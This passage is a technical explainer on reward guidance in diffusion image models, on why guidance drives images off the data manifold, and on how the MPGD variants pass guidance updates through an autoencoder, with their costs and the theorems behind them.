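# Keeping guided diffusion images realistic with an autoencoder's latent space

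## What is reward guidance, and why does it make images unrealistic?

A diffusion model is a neural network that generates an image by starting from random noise and removing it in many small steps. Reward guidance steers the model during generation, without retraining it. At each step, a separate function scores the emerging image, and the sampling program shifts the image slightly to raise the score. This score, or reward, can be any differentiable function of the image, meaning a computer can calculate how a small change to each pixel would change the score. Common choices are the probability that a classifier assigns to a label such as "goldfinch", a predicted aesthetic rating, or the similarity between a generated face and a photograph. Many papers describe this as minimizing a guidance loss, which is the negative of the reward.

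Reward guidance is flexible because one image model can serve many purposes with off-the-shelf rewards. But the reward often goes up while the image gets worse. Strong guidance can leave smeared shapes and odd textures, or an image with no visible trace of what the reward is meant to measure. Raising the reward without improving what it is meant to measure is called exploitation. One remedy uses an autoencoder, a pair of networks that compress and reconstruct images. Each guidance update is passed through the autoencoder, or guidance is applied to the compressed version of the image. This may make the images more realistic, or it may only make the exploitation harder to see.

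### The denoising step

To train a diffusion model, its developers mix a real image $x_0$ with random Gaussian noise $\epsilon$ and have the network predict the noise. The mixture at noise step $t$ is

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon,$$

where $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from nearly 1 (almost clean) to nearly 0 (almost pure noise) as $t$ grows. Write $\hat\epsilon$ for the network's prediction. Putting the prediction in place of the true noise and solving for $x_0$ gives the clean estimate, the model's guess partway through at the finished image:

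$$x_{0|t} = \frac{x_t - \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\hat\epsilon}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}.$$

Song, Meng and Ermon (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models*, built a fast sampler, DDIM, around this estimate (their $\alpha_t$ is the $\bar\alpha_t$ of most later papers). In its deterministic form one step is

$$x_{t-1} = \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\,\hat\epsilon + \sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\,x_{0|t}.$$

At each step, the sampler estimates the finished image, then adds back slightly less noise than before, reusing the predicted noise instead of drawing fresh noise. The same starting noise therefore always yields the same image. Song and colleagues produced good samples 10 to 50 times faster this way than with the earlier random procedure, and guidance papers commonly build on their sampler.

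Early in sampling, the clean estimate is poor. It approximates the average of all the clean images that could have produced $x_t$, and when $x_t$ is mostly noise, those images have little in common. *FreeDoM* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes the early estimates as extremely blurred. Dividing by $\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}$ also magnifies errors in the predicted noise. At $\bar\alpha_t = 0.01$, they become about ten times as large in the clean estimate.

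### Adding the gradient of a reward

The first classifier guidance relied on classifiers that could score the noisy $x_t$ directly, because their developers had trained them on noisy images. Few such classifiers exist, and training one for each new purpose is expensive. Training-free guidance avoids the expense by scoring the clean estimate, which an ordinary network trained on clean images can process. The basic method takes a normal denoising step and adds a gradient:

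$$x_{t-1} \leftarrow x_{t-1} + \rho_t\,\nabla_{x_t} R(x_{0|t}).$$

$R$ is the reward and $\rho_t$ sets the strength. For every number in the noisy image, the gradient gives how fast the reward would rise if that number rose. Calculating it takes a backward pass through the reward network and then through the diffusion model.

Diffusion Posterior Sampling (DPS, 2022) used this update to restore damaged images. *Manifold Preserving Guided Diffusion* (He, Murata and colleagues, 2023) describes the task as recovering an image $x$ from a measurement $y = A(x) + \text{noise}$, where $A$ might be a blur. The reward is $-\|y - A(x_{0|t})\|^2$, so an estimate $x_{0|t}$ scores well if blurring it reproduces the blurred photograph.

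FreeDoM extended the idea to nearly any pretrained network that can measure a distance between the clean estimate and a condition, such as a sketch, a segmentation map, a face identity or text. On faces, Yu and colleagues got good results within 100 steps. On ImageNet, a large and varied collection of photographs, the output often had little to do with the condition. Their fix, "time travel", adds noise to the result of a step to return it to the previous noise level, then runs the step again. They use it only in the middle of sampling, when most of the content takes shape.

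In *Universal Guidance for Diffusion Models*, Bansal, Chu and colleagues (2023) added the same gradient to the predicted noise and introduced a stronger variant called "backward guidance". It runs several steps of gradient descent on the clean estimate to find the change that best satisfies the condition, then adjusts the predicted noise to match. They needed this variant because increasing the ordinary gradient often made sampling unstable, with the image becoming unrealistic faster than the denoising steps could correct it. Reducing the gradient did not always help, because for complicated rewards there was sometimes no strength at which the image both looked natural and met the condition. They also resorted to repeated renoising.

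Part of the difficulty lies in what these methods calculate. Suppose the goal is to draw images in proportion to their natural probability times $\exp(R)$. The correct term is then the gradient of

$$\log\,\mathbb{E}\big[\exp R(x_0)\,\big|\,x_t\big],$$

which averages over every clean image that could lie behind $x_t$. The methods above average the images first and then calculate one reward for the blurry result. Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Improving Training-free Loss-based Diffusion Guidance*, note that this does not approximate the correct term, and they analyze training-free guidance as plain optimization instead. *DAPS++* (2025) likewise cites studies in which DPS behaves more like a search for the single most probable image than like a fair draw from the plausible ones. Optimization has no built-in preference for realistic images. The only pull toward realism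 comes from the diffusion model's own denoising, and a strong enough reward gradient can overpower it.

### Leaving the data manifold

Real photographs of goldfinches also score highly as goldfinches, so raising an image's score could produce a realistic one. It often doesn't, and the usual explanation is geometric.

An image can be treated as a point in a space with one axis per pixel value. Almost every point in that space looks like static. According to the manifold hypothesis, realistic images occupy a thin, curved set within it, the data manifold, whose dimension $k$ is far smaller than the dimension $d$ of the whole space. Noise spreads across the full space, as Li and He argue in *Back to Basics* (2025). *Transformers for Learning on Noisy and Task-Level Manifolds* (2025) estimates that $k$ is 25 for ImageNet's validation images, in a pixel space of more than 50,000 dimensions. Adding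 noise to the pixels quickly raised the estimate. Such figures are rough, and the hypothesis is an idealization. *Polynomial Denoisers on the Image Manifold* (2026) notes that real images concentrate near a manifold, not exactly on one.

At any point on the manifold, directions of change divide into two kinds. Tangent directions run along the manifold, as when the bird turns its head or the light shifts. Normal directions leave it, as when a faint pattern of pixel changes appears that no camera would record. Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, write $P_x$ for the projection onto the tangent directions at $x$. They measure how much of a gradient $g$ points off the manifold by

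$$\frac{\|g - P_x g\|^2}{\|g\|^2}.$$

The value is 0 for a gradient that lies along the manifold and 1 for one that points straight off it.

A toy case shows how this share can come close to 1. Suppose an "image" has two coordinates, $u$ along the manifold and $n$ perpendicular to it, with $n = 0$ for every real image. Only $u$ describes the picture's content. Suppose also that a classifier's score is $u + 10n$. The factor of 10 has no effect on the scores of real images, so training on them won't correct it. The gradient is $(1, 10)$, and 99% of it, by the measure above, is normal. A step of length 0.1 along the gradient raises the score by about 1 but changes $u$ by only about 0.01. Raising the score as much by moving along the manifold would take a step ten times as long and visibly change the image.

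A real pixel space has tens of thousands of normal directions, and the training data give almost no information about how a classifier should behave along them. Srinivas and colleagues similarly point out that even an ideal classifier, one with perfect knowledge of each class, has an undefined output off the manifold. But the size of the gradient's normal part varies with the classifier. Robust classifiers, which are trained to give stable answers under small perturbations, have gradients that look much like the directions in which a diffusion model denoises, while the gradients of standard classifiers look quite different.

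Keeping an image on the manifold does not by itself stop guidance from exploiting flaws in the reward. Srinivas and colleagues separate the part of an image that determines its label (the cat or the dog) from the part that does not (the background). If a flawed classifier treats grass as evidence of a dog, guidance could raise the "dog" score by adding grass, which would produce a realistic photograph of a lawn.

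How often guidance pushes samples off the manifold also depends on how accurate the clean estimate is. Lee and Lee (2026) showed this in *Not All Prediction Targets Keep Training-Free Diffusion Guidance on the Manifold*, using artificial data that lay close to two crossing lines in a space of up to 512 dimensions. They trained small networks that differed only in what they predicted, applied strong guidance, and counted how many of 10,000 samples landed near the lines. At 512 dimensions, 93.3% landed near the lines when the network predicted the clean data directly, but 0.5% did when it predicted the noise and the sampler had to recover the clean estimate by the error-magnifying division.

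Lee and Lee call a failure graceful when guidance misses its target but still produces a realistic image, and catastrophic when the image collapses. Standard evaluation barely distinguishes catastrophic failures from successes. Of the 17 recent papers on training-free guidance that they surveyed, 15 did not measure departure from the manifold and relied on tests such as classifier accuracy, which counts any image the classifier assigns to the target class as a success, even if the image has collapsed.

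### Why rewards trained on clean images are easier to fool

Shen and colleagues argue that training-free guidance is more exposed to this problem than the older kind that used noise-trained classifiers. Their concern is the adversarial gradient, a direction in which a tiny change to the input produces a disproportionate change in the output. A function without steep slopes cannot have one, and averaging over random noise flattens steep slopes. They prove that if a loss never exceeds $C$, its average over Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma_t$ has a slope of at most

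$$C\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi\sigma_t^2}} \approx \frac{0.8\,C}{\sigma_t}.$$

A classifier trained on noisy images approximates such an average, but one trained only on clean images has no guaranteed limit on its slope. The protection also weakens as sampling proceeds, because the bound on the slope rises from $0.8C$ at $\sigma_t = 1$ to $8C$ at $\sigma_t = 0.1$.

The theorem caps the slope for noise-trained classifiers but does not establish that ordinary ones are steep in practice, so Shen and colleagues looked for evidence in generated images. They started from a random background and followed a classifier's gradient for 1,000 steps without a diffusion model, once for the class "cock" and once for "goldfinch". The noise-trained classifier produced images that resembled the birds, while ResNet-50, a standard classifier trained on clean images, produced nothing recognizable. In another test, they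 used ResNet-50 to guide a diffusion model toward "indigo bird" and tracked the classifier's loss, with 100 real photographs of the species for comparison. The loss could become low even in a run that failed to produce the bird.

Two classes are a small sample, but the pattern fits the geometry. Noise training reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, since an adversarially robust classifier gave more vivid images than the noise-trained one. Shen and colleagues propose averaging the gradient over random shifts, resizings, color changes and cutouts of the clean estimate, which brought out the target's color and shape even with ResNet-50. They concede that fully eliminating adversarial gradients requires further training. Their method changes the reward, while an autoencoder instead restricts the images that guidance can reach.

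### Autoencoders and latent diffusion

An autoencoder consists of an encoder $E$, which turns an image into a latent code $z = E(x)$, and a decoder $D$, which turns a code into an image. The code is a much smaller array of numbers than the image and can't represent arbitrary pixel patterns, so training pushes the two networks to preserve what real images have in common and drop the rest. He and colleagues built their method, Manifold Preserving Guided Diffusion, on the hope that this bottleneck makes latent codes serve as coordinates on the data manifold.

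Stable Diffusion, a widely used text-to-image model, has an autoencoder based on the design in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021). A color image of 512 by 512 pixels holds $512 \times 512 \times 3 = 786{,}432$ numbers. The encoder divides the height and width by 8 and outputs four channels, which gives $64 \times 64 \times 4 = 16{,}384$ numbers, a 48th of the original.

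The autoencoder is trained to reconstruct each real image $x$ as $D(E(x))$. A reconstruction loss compares the two images pixel by pixel, but used alone it tends to produce blurry images. A perceptual loss compares the features that a pretrained vision network extracts from each image. An adversarial loss comes from a discriminator, a network that learns to distinguish real image patches from reconstructed ones, so the decoder has to produce convincing local texture. A small penalty keeps the codes from spreading out without limit.

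Rombach and colleagues say that the perceptual and adversarial losses confine reconstructions to the image manifold by enforcing local realism. This claim covers only patches, and only codes that the encoder produced from real images. A picture can have flawless texture everywhere and still show a bird with three wings. The decoder range, meaning all the images the decoder can produce from any code, is also far larger than the set of reconstructions. If natural images vary in something like 25 independent directions, or even a few hundred, then a code of 16,384 numbers can vary in many ways that match no real image.

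A pixel diffusion model denoises the image itself. A latent diffusion model denoises a code using the same formulas, with $z_t$ and $z_{0|t}$ in place of $x_t$ and $x_{0|t}$, and normally decodes only the final result. Li and He note that latent diffusion has become the default in the field, although their own model works directly on pixels. Reward guidance requires running the decoder much more often, because most rewards score images, not codes. Bansal and colleagues guide Stable Diffusion by decoding the clean estimate at every step and scoring $R(D(z_{0|t}))$. Backpropagating the gradient through the decoder to the code removes any pixel change that the decoder cannot produce. The remaining gradient depends on the decoder gain, which is how strongly the decoded image changes when the code moves in a given direction.

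*Adversarial Training for Pixel Diffusion* (2026) provides some indirect evidence that a fixed decoder limits which images a model can produce. Further training against a discriminator corrected the fine detail in pixel models but barely changed it in latent ones. The share of high-frequency content in decoded images went from 2.2% to 2.3% in SANA and from 2.1% to 1.9% in PixArt-α, both latent models. The experiment changed the models' weights and did not involve guidance, so it does not show whether a fixed decoder improves guided images.

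### Two hypotheses about the latent space

On the first hypothesis, the latent space acts as a regularizer that keeps images realistic. The bottleneck removes the part of the reward gradient that is perpendicular to the set of real images, and the remaining part changes the image only in ways that real images vary. If so, guidance through the latent space should give more realistic images than guidance in pixels at the same level of reward, and realism should decline gradually as guidance gets stronger. The gain in reward should also persist when a different reward model or a human judge scores the images. The guided codes should stay similar to codes of real images, so decoding and re-encoding a guided code $z$ should return nearly the same code, $E(D(z)) \approx z$.

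The second hypothesis is that the decoder hides exploitation of the reward. The decoder learned to produce photographic texture through adversarial training, and it may do so even for codes that correspond to nothing real. The static seen in pixel-space failures would then vanish, while the reward kept rising through changes that mean nothing to a viewer. If so, the images should look clean, but much of the gain should disappear when measured with a second reward model. Guided codes should drift away from those the encoder produces, and $E(D(z))$ should no longer return $z$. Stronger guidance should eventually produce decoder artifacts, which are flaws the decoder creates from unfamiliar codes.

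Under both hypotheses, images should look cleaner at moderate strength, so a realism score alone cannot distinguish between them. Scoring with a network that wasn't used for guidance is more informative. Shen and colleagues did this by guiding with one version of CLIP, a network that rates how well an image matches a caption, and evaluating with a larger one. This check is weaker if the two networks make the same mistakes. The hypotheses could also both be right, with the latent space keeping images realistic under gentle guidance and hiding exploitation under strong guidance. Neither hypothesis implies any protection against the classifier that rewards grass, because a lawn with no dog is a realistic image with an ordinary latent code and would pass every test of realism.

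## How is a guidance update passed through an autoencoder?

Manifold Preserving Guided Diffusion (MPGD), by He and colleagues, applies the reward gradient to the clean estimate instead of the noisy image, which reduces the computation needed for guidance. This works without an autoencoder, but three variants of MPGD also pass the gradient through one to try to keep the image realistic.

### The shortcut

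The formulas below use the guidance loss $L$, the negative of the reward, so guidance subtracts the gradient. For a pixel model, one step of MPGD without an autoencoder runs as follows:

1. Run the diffusion model on $x_t$ to get the predicted noise $\hat\epsilon$.
2. Compute the clean estimate $x_{0|t}$ from $x_t$ and $\hat\epsilon$, as in ordinary sampling.
3. Calculate the gradient of the loss at the clean estimate, $g = \nabla L(x_{0|t})$, and move the estimate against it: $x'_{0|t} = x_{0|t} - c_t\,g$.
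4. Mix the result with noise: $x_{t-1} = \sigma_t\,\epsilon + s_t\,\hat\epsilon + \sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\,x'_{0|t}$.

Here $c_t$ sets the guidance strength, $\epsilon$ is fresh random noise, and $\sigma_t$ sets how much of that noise the sampler uses. The predicted noise supplies the rest, with a weight $s_t$ that satisfies $s_t^2 + \sigma_t^2 = 1-\bar\alpha_{t-1}$. When $\sigma_t = 0$, step 4 is the deterministic DDIM step. It reuses the noise predicted in step 1, so guidance changes the estimated image but not the predicted noise.

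DPS differentiates the loss with respect to $x_t$, so its backward pass includes the diffusion model. In MPGD the backward pass stops at $x_{0|t}$, and the diffusion model only runs forward. The chain rule shows what this leaves out:

$$\nabla_{x_t}L = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}\left[\nabla_{x_{0|t}}L \;-\; \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\left(\frac{\partial\hat\epsilon}{\partial x_t}\right)^{\!\top}\nabla_{x_{0|t}}L\right].$$

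MPGD keeps the first term and drops the second, which accounts for how the predicted noise would respond to a change in $x_t$. He and colleagues show that if the product in the second term never exceeds $\kappa$ in size, and $c_t$ is matched to the DPS strength $\rho_t$, the two methods' results differ by at most

$$\kappa\,\rho_t\,\frac{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}.$$

The fraction is about 10 when $\bar\alpha_t = 0.01$ and about 0.1 when $\bar\alpha_t = 0.99$. The bound therefore allows large differences early in sampling but only much smaller ones near the end.

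The dropped term does more than add expense. For an ideal denoiser, the full gradient equals

$$\nabla_{x_t}L = \frac{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\mathrm{Cov}(x_0\,|\,x_t)\;\nabla_{x_{0|t}}L.$$

The covariance describes how the clean images that could have produced $x_t$ differ from one another. Multiplying the gradient by it strengthens the gradient in directions where those images vary and removes it in directions where they don't. Full backpropagation therefore filters the gradient, though only approximately with a real diffusion model. The shortcut omits this filter. An autoencoder can replace it, but the autoencoder learned its filter from images in general, whereas the covariance is specific to the current $x_t$.

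### MPGD-AE: filtering the pixel gradient

MPGD-AE changes only step 3, which becomes

$$x'_{0|t} = x_{0|t} - c_t\,\nabla_{x_{0|t}} L\big(D(E(x_{0|t}))\big).$$

The program encodes the clean estimate, decodes the code and scores the reconstruction. It then differentiates the loss with respect to the pixels of the original estimate, so the backward pass runs through the reward network, the decoder and the encoder. The program uses the reconstruction only to calculate this gradient, which it subtracts from the original estimate before passing the result to step 4.

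The earlier toy image, with $u$ along the manifold, $n$ perpendicular to it and a score of $u + 10n$, shows the intended effect. With $c_t = 0.1$, the plain shortcut moves the image by $(0.1, 1)$, almost entirely off the manifold. Suppose an autoencoder stores only $u$, so that the encoder outputs $z = u/2$ and the decoder returns $(2z, 0)$. The reconstruction of $(u, n)$ is then $(u, 0)$, whose score is just $u$. The gradient is therefore $(1, 0)$, and MPGD-AE moves the image by $(0.1, 0)$.

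MPGD-AE filters only the change that guidance makes, so if the clean estimate already had $n = 0.5$, perhaps because of an error in the diffusion model, it still has $n = 0.5$ afterward.

The filter is also less exact with real networks. The gradient reaches the pixels through the encoder, so it points in directions the encoder is sensitive to, but the decoder may not be able to change an image in those directions. If an encoder responds strongly to a faint pixel pattern, MPGD-AE can add that pattern to the image. The encoder's and decoder's directions coincide under the assumptions of He and colleagues' theorems, which *Denoising as Projection* (2026) describes as an idealized linear manifold and a perfect autoencoder.

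### MPGD-Z: stepping in the code

MPGD-Z changes the latent code and then decodes it:

$$z = E(x_{0|t}), \qquad z' = z - c_t\,\nabla_z L(D(z)), \qquad x'_{0|t} = D(z').$$

The backward pass runs through the reward network and the decoder. The encoder only runs forward. The decoder runs forward twice, once to score $z$ and once to turn $z'$ back into pixels.

In this form, $x'_{0|t}$ always lies in the decoder range. The size of the update also depends on the decoder gain. In the toy example the gain is 2, so the score rises by 2 for each unit of $z$, and the code moves by 0.2. Decoding doubles this, and $u$ moves by 0.4, four times as far as in MPGD-AE. The gain enters once in the gradient and again in the decoding. For a small step with a real decoder, the image changes by approximately

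$$-c_t\,J J^{\top}\,\nabla_x L,$$

where $J$ is the decoder's Jacobian, the matrix of rates at which each pixel responds to each number in the code. Besides removing directions that the decoder can't produce, this product favors those in which the decoder has a high gain.

It also complicates comparisons between the variants. In their super-resolution and deblurring experiments, He and colleagues gave the plain shortcut, MPGD-AE and MPGD-Z the same guidance weight, which was 20, 10 or 5 depending on the number of sampling steps. The same weight can change the image by different amounts in different variants, so one variant's images may look more realistic simply because guidance changed them less.

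The formula above is not quite what He and colleagues ran. Autoencoders lose some detail, and decoding at every step would replace the clean estimate with its reconstruction again and again, even with guidance turned off. To avoid this, they measured the reconstruction error before the update and added it back afterward:

$$\Delta = x_{0|t} - D(z), \qquad x'_{0|t} = D(z') + \Delta.$$

Substituting the first equation into the second gives

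$$x'_{0|t} = x_{0|t} + \big[D(z') - D(z)\big].$$

The autoencoder thus contributes only the difference between two decoded images. If guidance is off, $z' = z$ and the clean estimate is unchanged, as it should be. But the result no longer has to lie in the decoder range. In the toy example, an estimate with $n = 0.5$ would come out of the decoder with $n = 0$, and the correction restores $n = 0.5$. Anything the autoencoder can't represent remains after the update, whether it is real detail in a face or an unrealistic pattern.

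He et al. describe these steps as manifold projection. Projecting a point onto a set normally means replacing it with the nearest point in the set, which neither pixel variant does to the clean estimate.

### The restricted time window

He et al. count diffusion time from 1 (pure noise) down to 0 (the finished image). They used the autoencoder in MPGD-AE only from time 0.5 to 0.3, which would be about a fifth of the steps if evenly spaced. Outside that window, step 3 is the plain shortcut.

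The only reason they give for leaving out the early steps is efficiency. Another may be that the clean estimate is still blurry then, while ordinary autoencoders learn from sharp images. Models that predict the clean image directly, which did best in Lee and Lee's experiments, might give the encoder better inputs.

Leaving the autoencoder out of the late steps is harder to reconcile with He and colleagues' own measurements. They scaled the loss gradient and the diffusion model's score (the direction in which images become more likely under the model) to unit length and took their inner product. They treated values far from 0 as a sign that guidance was pushing the sample off the manifold. DPS deviated strongly from 0 at the start of sampling, and the plain shortcut deviated moderately at the end. Using an autoencoder from time 0.5 to 0 brought the values close to 0. The shorter window stops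 at 0.3, so the last steps use the plain shortcut, though He and colleagues report that the samples were still of high quality.

The sampler adds no noise at the last step, so the finished image is $x'_{0|t}$. With the short window, that image comes from the plain shortcut, not from a decoder. In MPGD-Z, it is a decoded image plus a leftover that the autoencoder could not reconstruct. Experiments with these two variants therefore test whether a filtered gradient helps. They offer little evidence on whether confining images to the decoder range makes them realistic, or on whether a decoder would hide exploitation behind convincing texture.

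### MPGD-LDM: the latent model's own estimate

A latent diffusion model already works with codes, so MPGD-LDM needs no encoder. It computes the clean estimate $z_{0|t}$, decodes it to score it, and moves the code:

$$z'_{0|t} = z_{0|t} - c_t\,\nabla_{z_{0|t}} L\big(D(z_{0|t})\big).$$

The sampler mixes $z'_{0|t}$ with noise to form $z_{t-1}$, as in step 4 above, and decodes the final code at the end. The backward pass runs through the reward network and the decoder. There is no reconstruction error to add back and no restricted window, because the sampler never converts the estimate to pixels and back.

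Earlier methods, such as Bansal and colleagues' universal guidance, already decoded a latent model's clean estimate to score it. *A Survey on Diffusion Models for Inverse Problems* (2024) sets the older update beside MPGD's. Both use the same decoder and loss, but the older update takes the gradient with respect to the noisy code, while MPGD's takes it with respect to the clean estimate. MPGD-LDM therefore contributes this shortcut but not the filtering by the decoder, which occurs in any method that guides a latent model through its decoder.

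MPGD-LDM is also the only variant whose finished image must lie in the decoder's range, as is true of every image from a latent model, guided or not. The update does not ensure that $z'_{0|t}$ stays close to the codes that an encoder produces from real images. This depends on the remaining denoising steps, or on an added penalty on the round trip $E(D(z))$.

### What the variants cost

The variants differ in which networks the backward pass must go through. This pass takes time, and the program must store the intermediate results of every network it goes through.

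| Method | Gradient with respect to | Backward pass through | What the sampler carries forward |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPS, pixel model | noisy image $x_t$ | reward network, diffusion model | shifted noisy image |
| MPGD, no autoencoder | clean estimate $x_{0\|t}$ | reward network | shifted clean estimate |
| MPGD-AE | clean estimate $x_{0\|t}$ | reward network, decoder, encoder | shifted clean estimate |
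| MPGD-Z | code $E(x_{0\|t})$ | reward network, decoder | decoded new code plus reconstruction error |
| MPGD-LDM | latent clean estimate $z_{0\|t}$ | reward network, decoder | new code |

He et al. timed the pixel variants on 256 by 256 pixel faces, with a face-recognition reward and 50 sampling steps. An unguided image took 3.41 seconds. The plain shortcut took 5.82 seconds, MPGD-Z 6.93 and MPGD-AE 7.78, while FreeDoM, which differentiates through the diffusion model, took 10.65. MPGD-AE added about 2 seconds to the plain shortcut. If the timed runs used the short window, only about ten steps included the autoencoder, which added roughly 0.2 seconds to each. That is longer than an entire step of the plain shortcut, which takes about 0.12 seconds, so it is understandable to limit the autoencoder to some of the steps.

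The test on latent models used Stable Diffusion with 100 steps and a reward for matching the style of a reference picture. Compared with an unguided run, FreeDoM added 12.6 seconds and 6.5 gigabytes of memory, while MPGD-LDM added 5.9 seconds and 4.7 gigabytes. MPGD-LDM's shortcut cut the added time by about half but the added memory by only about a quarter, probably because the program must still store the decoder's intermediate results. Part of the time difference may also arise because FreeDoM repeats steps.

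Decoding takes up a larger share of the total time when the diffusion model is fast. In *RadAG*, Jeon and Kim (2026) timed each stage of DPS-style guidance on FLUX.2-klein, a family of recent latent models that need only four sampling steps. The reward was PickScore, a network trained to predict which images people prefer. On the model with 4 billion parameters, each image took 2.75 seconds. The backward pass through the diffusion model took 1.13 seconds of this, and running the decoder and the reward network forward and backward took 0.98 seconds.

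MPGD's shortcut removes the slowest part of guidance. By subtraction, this would reduce the total on the smaller model to about 1.62 seconds. The decoder and reward network, which produce and score an image at every step, would then take up 60% of the total on that model and 46% on the model with 9 billion parameters.

A program can decode less when the reward depends on only part of the output. Jeon and Kim also timed Frame Guidance, a method for guiding video models, with a reward that made the last frame of a video match the first. The program decoded only the codes needed for those two frames. The backward pass through the decoder and reward took 0.4% of the total time, compared with 60% for the backward pass through the video model.

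Repeating the update multiplies these drawbacks. MPGD allows several gradient steps per denoising step, or time travel as in FreeDoM. He and colleagues found that the right number of repetitions depended on how much the image had to change. More repetitions helped with the prompt "a headshot of a man" when the run would otherwise have produced a woman. Adding red lipstick needed fewer, and unnatural artifacts began to appear in the background with 7 or 15 repetitions. They suspect that unlimited optimization, at any realistic step size, would move the image far from the data.

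### What later methods kept

Several later methods use some form of the shortcut without a separate autoencoder. One likely reason is that latent models, which already include a decoder, have become the default, so MPGD-AE and MPGD-Z have fewer uses.

*How to Guide Your Flow* (2026) describes a similar shortcut in FlowChef, a guidance method for flow models. These models predict a velocity that moves noise toward an image, and the sampler can use this velocity to estimate the clean image. FlowChef's "gradient skipping" takes the reward gradient at that estimate and ignores the estimate's derivative with respect to the current sample. It then adds the gradient directly to the next sample, whereas MPGD first changes the clean estimate and then mixes in noise. According to Jeon and Kim, another method, LAGS, approximates the skipped derivative by comparing two runs of the diffusion model, which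 requires an extra forward pass per step.

Jeon and Kim's method falls between the shortcut and full backpropagation. On the smaller FLUX.2-klein model, the backward pass crosses the reward network, the decoder and only the last 4 of the diffusion model's 25 blocks. This made the part of the pass inside the diffusion model about six times faster than in DPS. An extended version, RadAG+, combines a guided clean estimate with unguided noise, as MPGD does in step 4. Jeon and Kim took the idea from CFG++, a modification of classifier-free guidance, which steers a model by exaggerating the difference that a text prompt makes to its prediction. When they added only this change to their basic method on the smaller model, PickScore rose slightly, from 25.28 to 25.42, and two scores not used for guidance barely changed. Keeping the noise unguided therefore accounted for little of the improvement over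 the unguided model, which had a PickScore of about 22.9.

*Unified Control for Inference-Time Guidance of Denoising Diffusion Models* (2025) keeps the full gradient. It decodes the clean estimate and scores it, as MPGD-LDM does, but differentiates with respect to the noisy code. Another approach trains a network to predict the eventual reward directly from the noisy code. *VaLoP* (2026) notes that such networks avoid both the clean estimate and the decoder, but that their predictions are inaccurate early in sampling. Its proposed correction reintroduces a backward pass through the diffusion model at every step.

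Some methods constrain the update without an autoencoder. *Diffusion State-Guided Projected Gradient for Inverse Problems* (2024) projects the gradient onto a set of directions computed from the current noisy sample. In *DiffRGD*, Liao, Peng and colleagues (2026) argue that MPGD is unstable because it relies on a perfect encoder, which does not exist in practice. They instead keep the sample on a sphere centered on the predicted mean. In ordinary sampling with fresh noise, $x_{t-1}$ is this mean plus Gaussian noise, and the length of that noise hardly varies in a space with many dimensions. Liao and colleagues draw the length at random and let guidance change only the direction. They remove the part of the gradient that points toward or away from the mean, take a step, and rescale the result so it lies on the sphere again.

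They do this three times per denoising step, each time differentiating through the diffusion model, which loses the savings from MPGD's shortcut. Unlike an autoencoder, the sphere constrains only the amount of noise. It allows every direction on its surface, so the diffusion model has to determine which of those directions lead to realistic images.

The scheme does not cover classifier-free guidance. Esmati, Hyung and colleagues (2026) note in *Probability-Conserving Flow Guidance* that He and colleagues designed MPGD for guidance by a loss, whereas classifier-free guidance combines two of the model's predictions and has no loss to send through a decoder. Esmati, Hyung and colleagues instead weaken the part of the guidance that points along the model's score and reduce guidance near the end of sampling, without using an autoencoder.

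## When does a projected update stay on the data manifold?

He et al. offer proofs that MPGD's guided samples stay on the data manifold. The proofs assume an ideal autoencoder, and one step does not follow even under that assumption.

### What the theorems state

Let $\mathcal M$ be the data manifold, with dimension $k$, inside a pixel space of dimension $d$. Noisy images don't lie on $\mathcal M$, so He and colleagues first work out where they do lie. Gaussian noise pushes an image away from $\mathcal M$ in all $d-k$ normal directions at once, and with so many directions the total distance hardly varies. Noisy images at step $t$ therefore cluster at a distance of about

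$$\sqrt{(1-\bar\alpha_t)(d-k)}$$

from a scaled copy of $\mathcal M$. For a color image of 256 by 256 pixels, with $k=25$ and almost pure noise, this distance is about 443, and it typically varies by less than 1.

Theorem 1 covers a single MPGD step. If the loss gradient at the clean estimate is tangent to $\mathcal M$, the next noisy sample lies at the right distance from $\mathcal M$ for its noise level, so the diffusion model receives the kind of input it was trained on. According to Theorem 2, MPGD-AE's gradient is tangent to $\mathcal M$. Two further results concern the other variants.

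| Result | Conclusion | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Theorem 1 | After a step along a tangent gradient, the noisy sample is at the right distance from $\mathcal M$ | flat manifold, optimal diffusion model |
| Theorem 2 | MPGD-AE's gradient is tangent to $\mathcal M$ | perfect autoencoder |
| Proposition 3 | MPGD-Z's new clean estimate lies on $\mathcal M$ | flat manifold, perfect autoencoder |
| Proposition 4 | MPGD-LDM's finished image lies on $\mathcal M$ | perfect autoencoder |

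Here, a flat manifold is a linear subspace, such as a line or plane through the origin. An optimal diffusion model recovers the exact noise in any noisy image. A perfect autoencoder reconstructs every image $x$ on $\mathcal M$ exactly, so $D(E(x)) = x$. Its decoder can produce every image on $\mathcal M$ and no others, and encoding a decoded image returns the original code, so $E(D(z)) = z$ for every code $z$.

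### The flat manifold and the optimal model

The proof of Theorem 1 goes one sampling step at a time. Suppose the current sample is an image on $\mathcal M$ plus noise. An optimal model predicts the noise exactly, so the clean estimate is that image. A tangent step from it stays on $\mathcal M$, because a flat manifold and its tangent space are the same set. Adding noise again gives an image on $\mathcal M$ plus noise, so the same argument applies to each remaining step.

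Real images don't form a flat set. If they did, the average of any two photographs would be a realistic photograph instead of a double exposure. The negative of any photograph would also be realistic, since diffusion models usually center pixel values at zero.

A tangent step from a point on a curved manifold ends slightly off the manifold. On a circle of radius 1, a tangent step of length $s$ ends at radius $\sqrt{1+s^2}$, about $s^2/2$ outside the circle. The error is 0.005 for a step of 0.1 and 0.08 for a step of 0.4. *Diffusion State-Guided Projected Gradient for Inverse Problems* treats tangent projection as a first-order approximation to projection onto a curved manifold. Small steps help, but their errors add up. Fifty successive tangent steps of 0.1, with no correction between them, would end at radius 1.22. The diffusion model denoises between guidance steps, which may correct some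 of the error.

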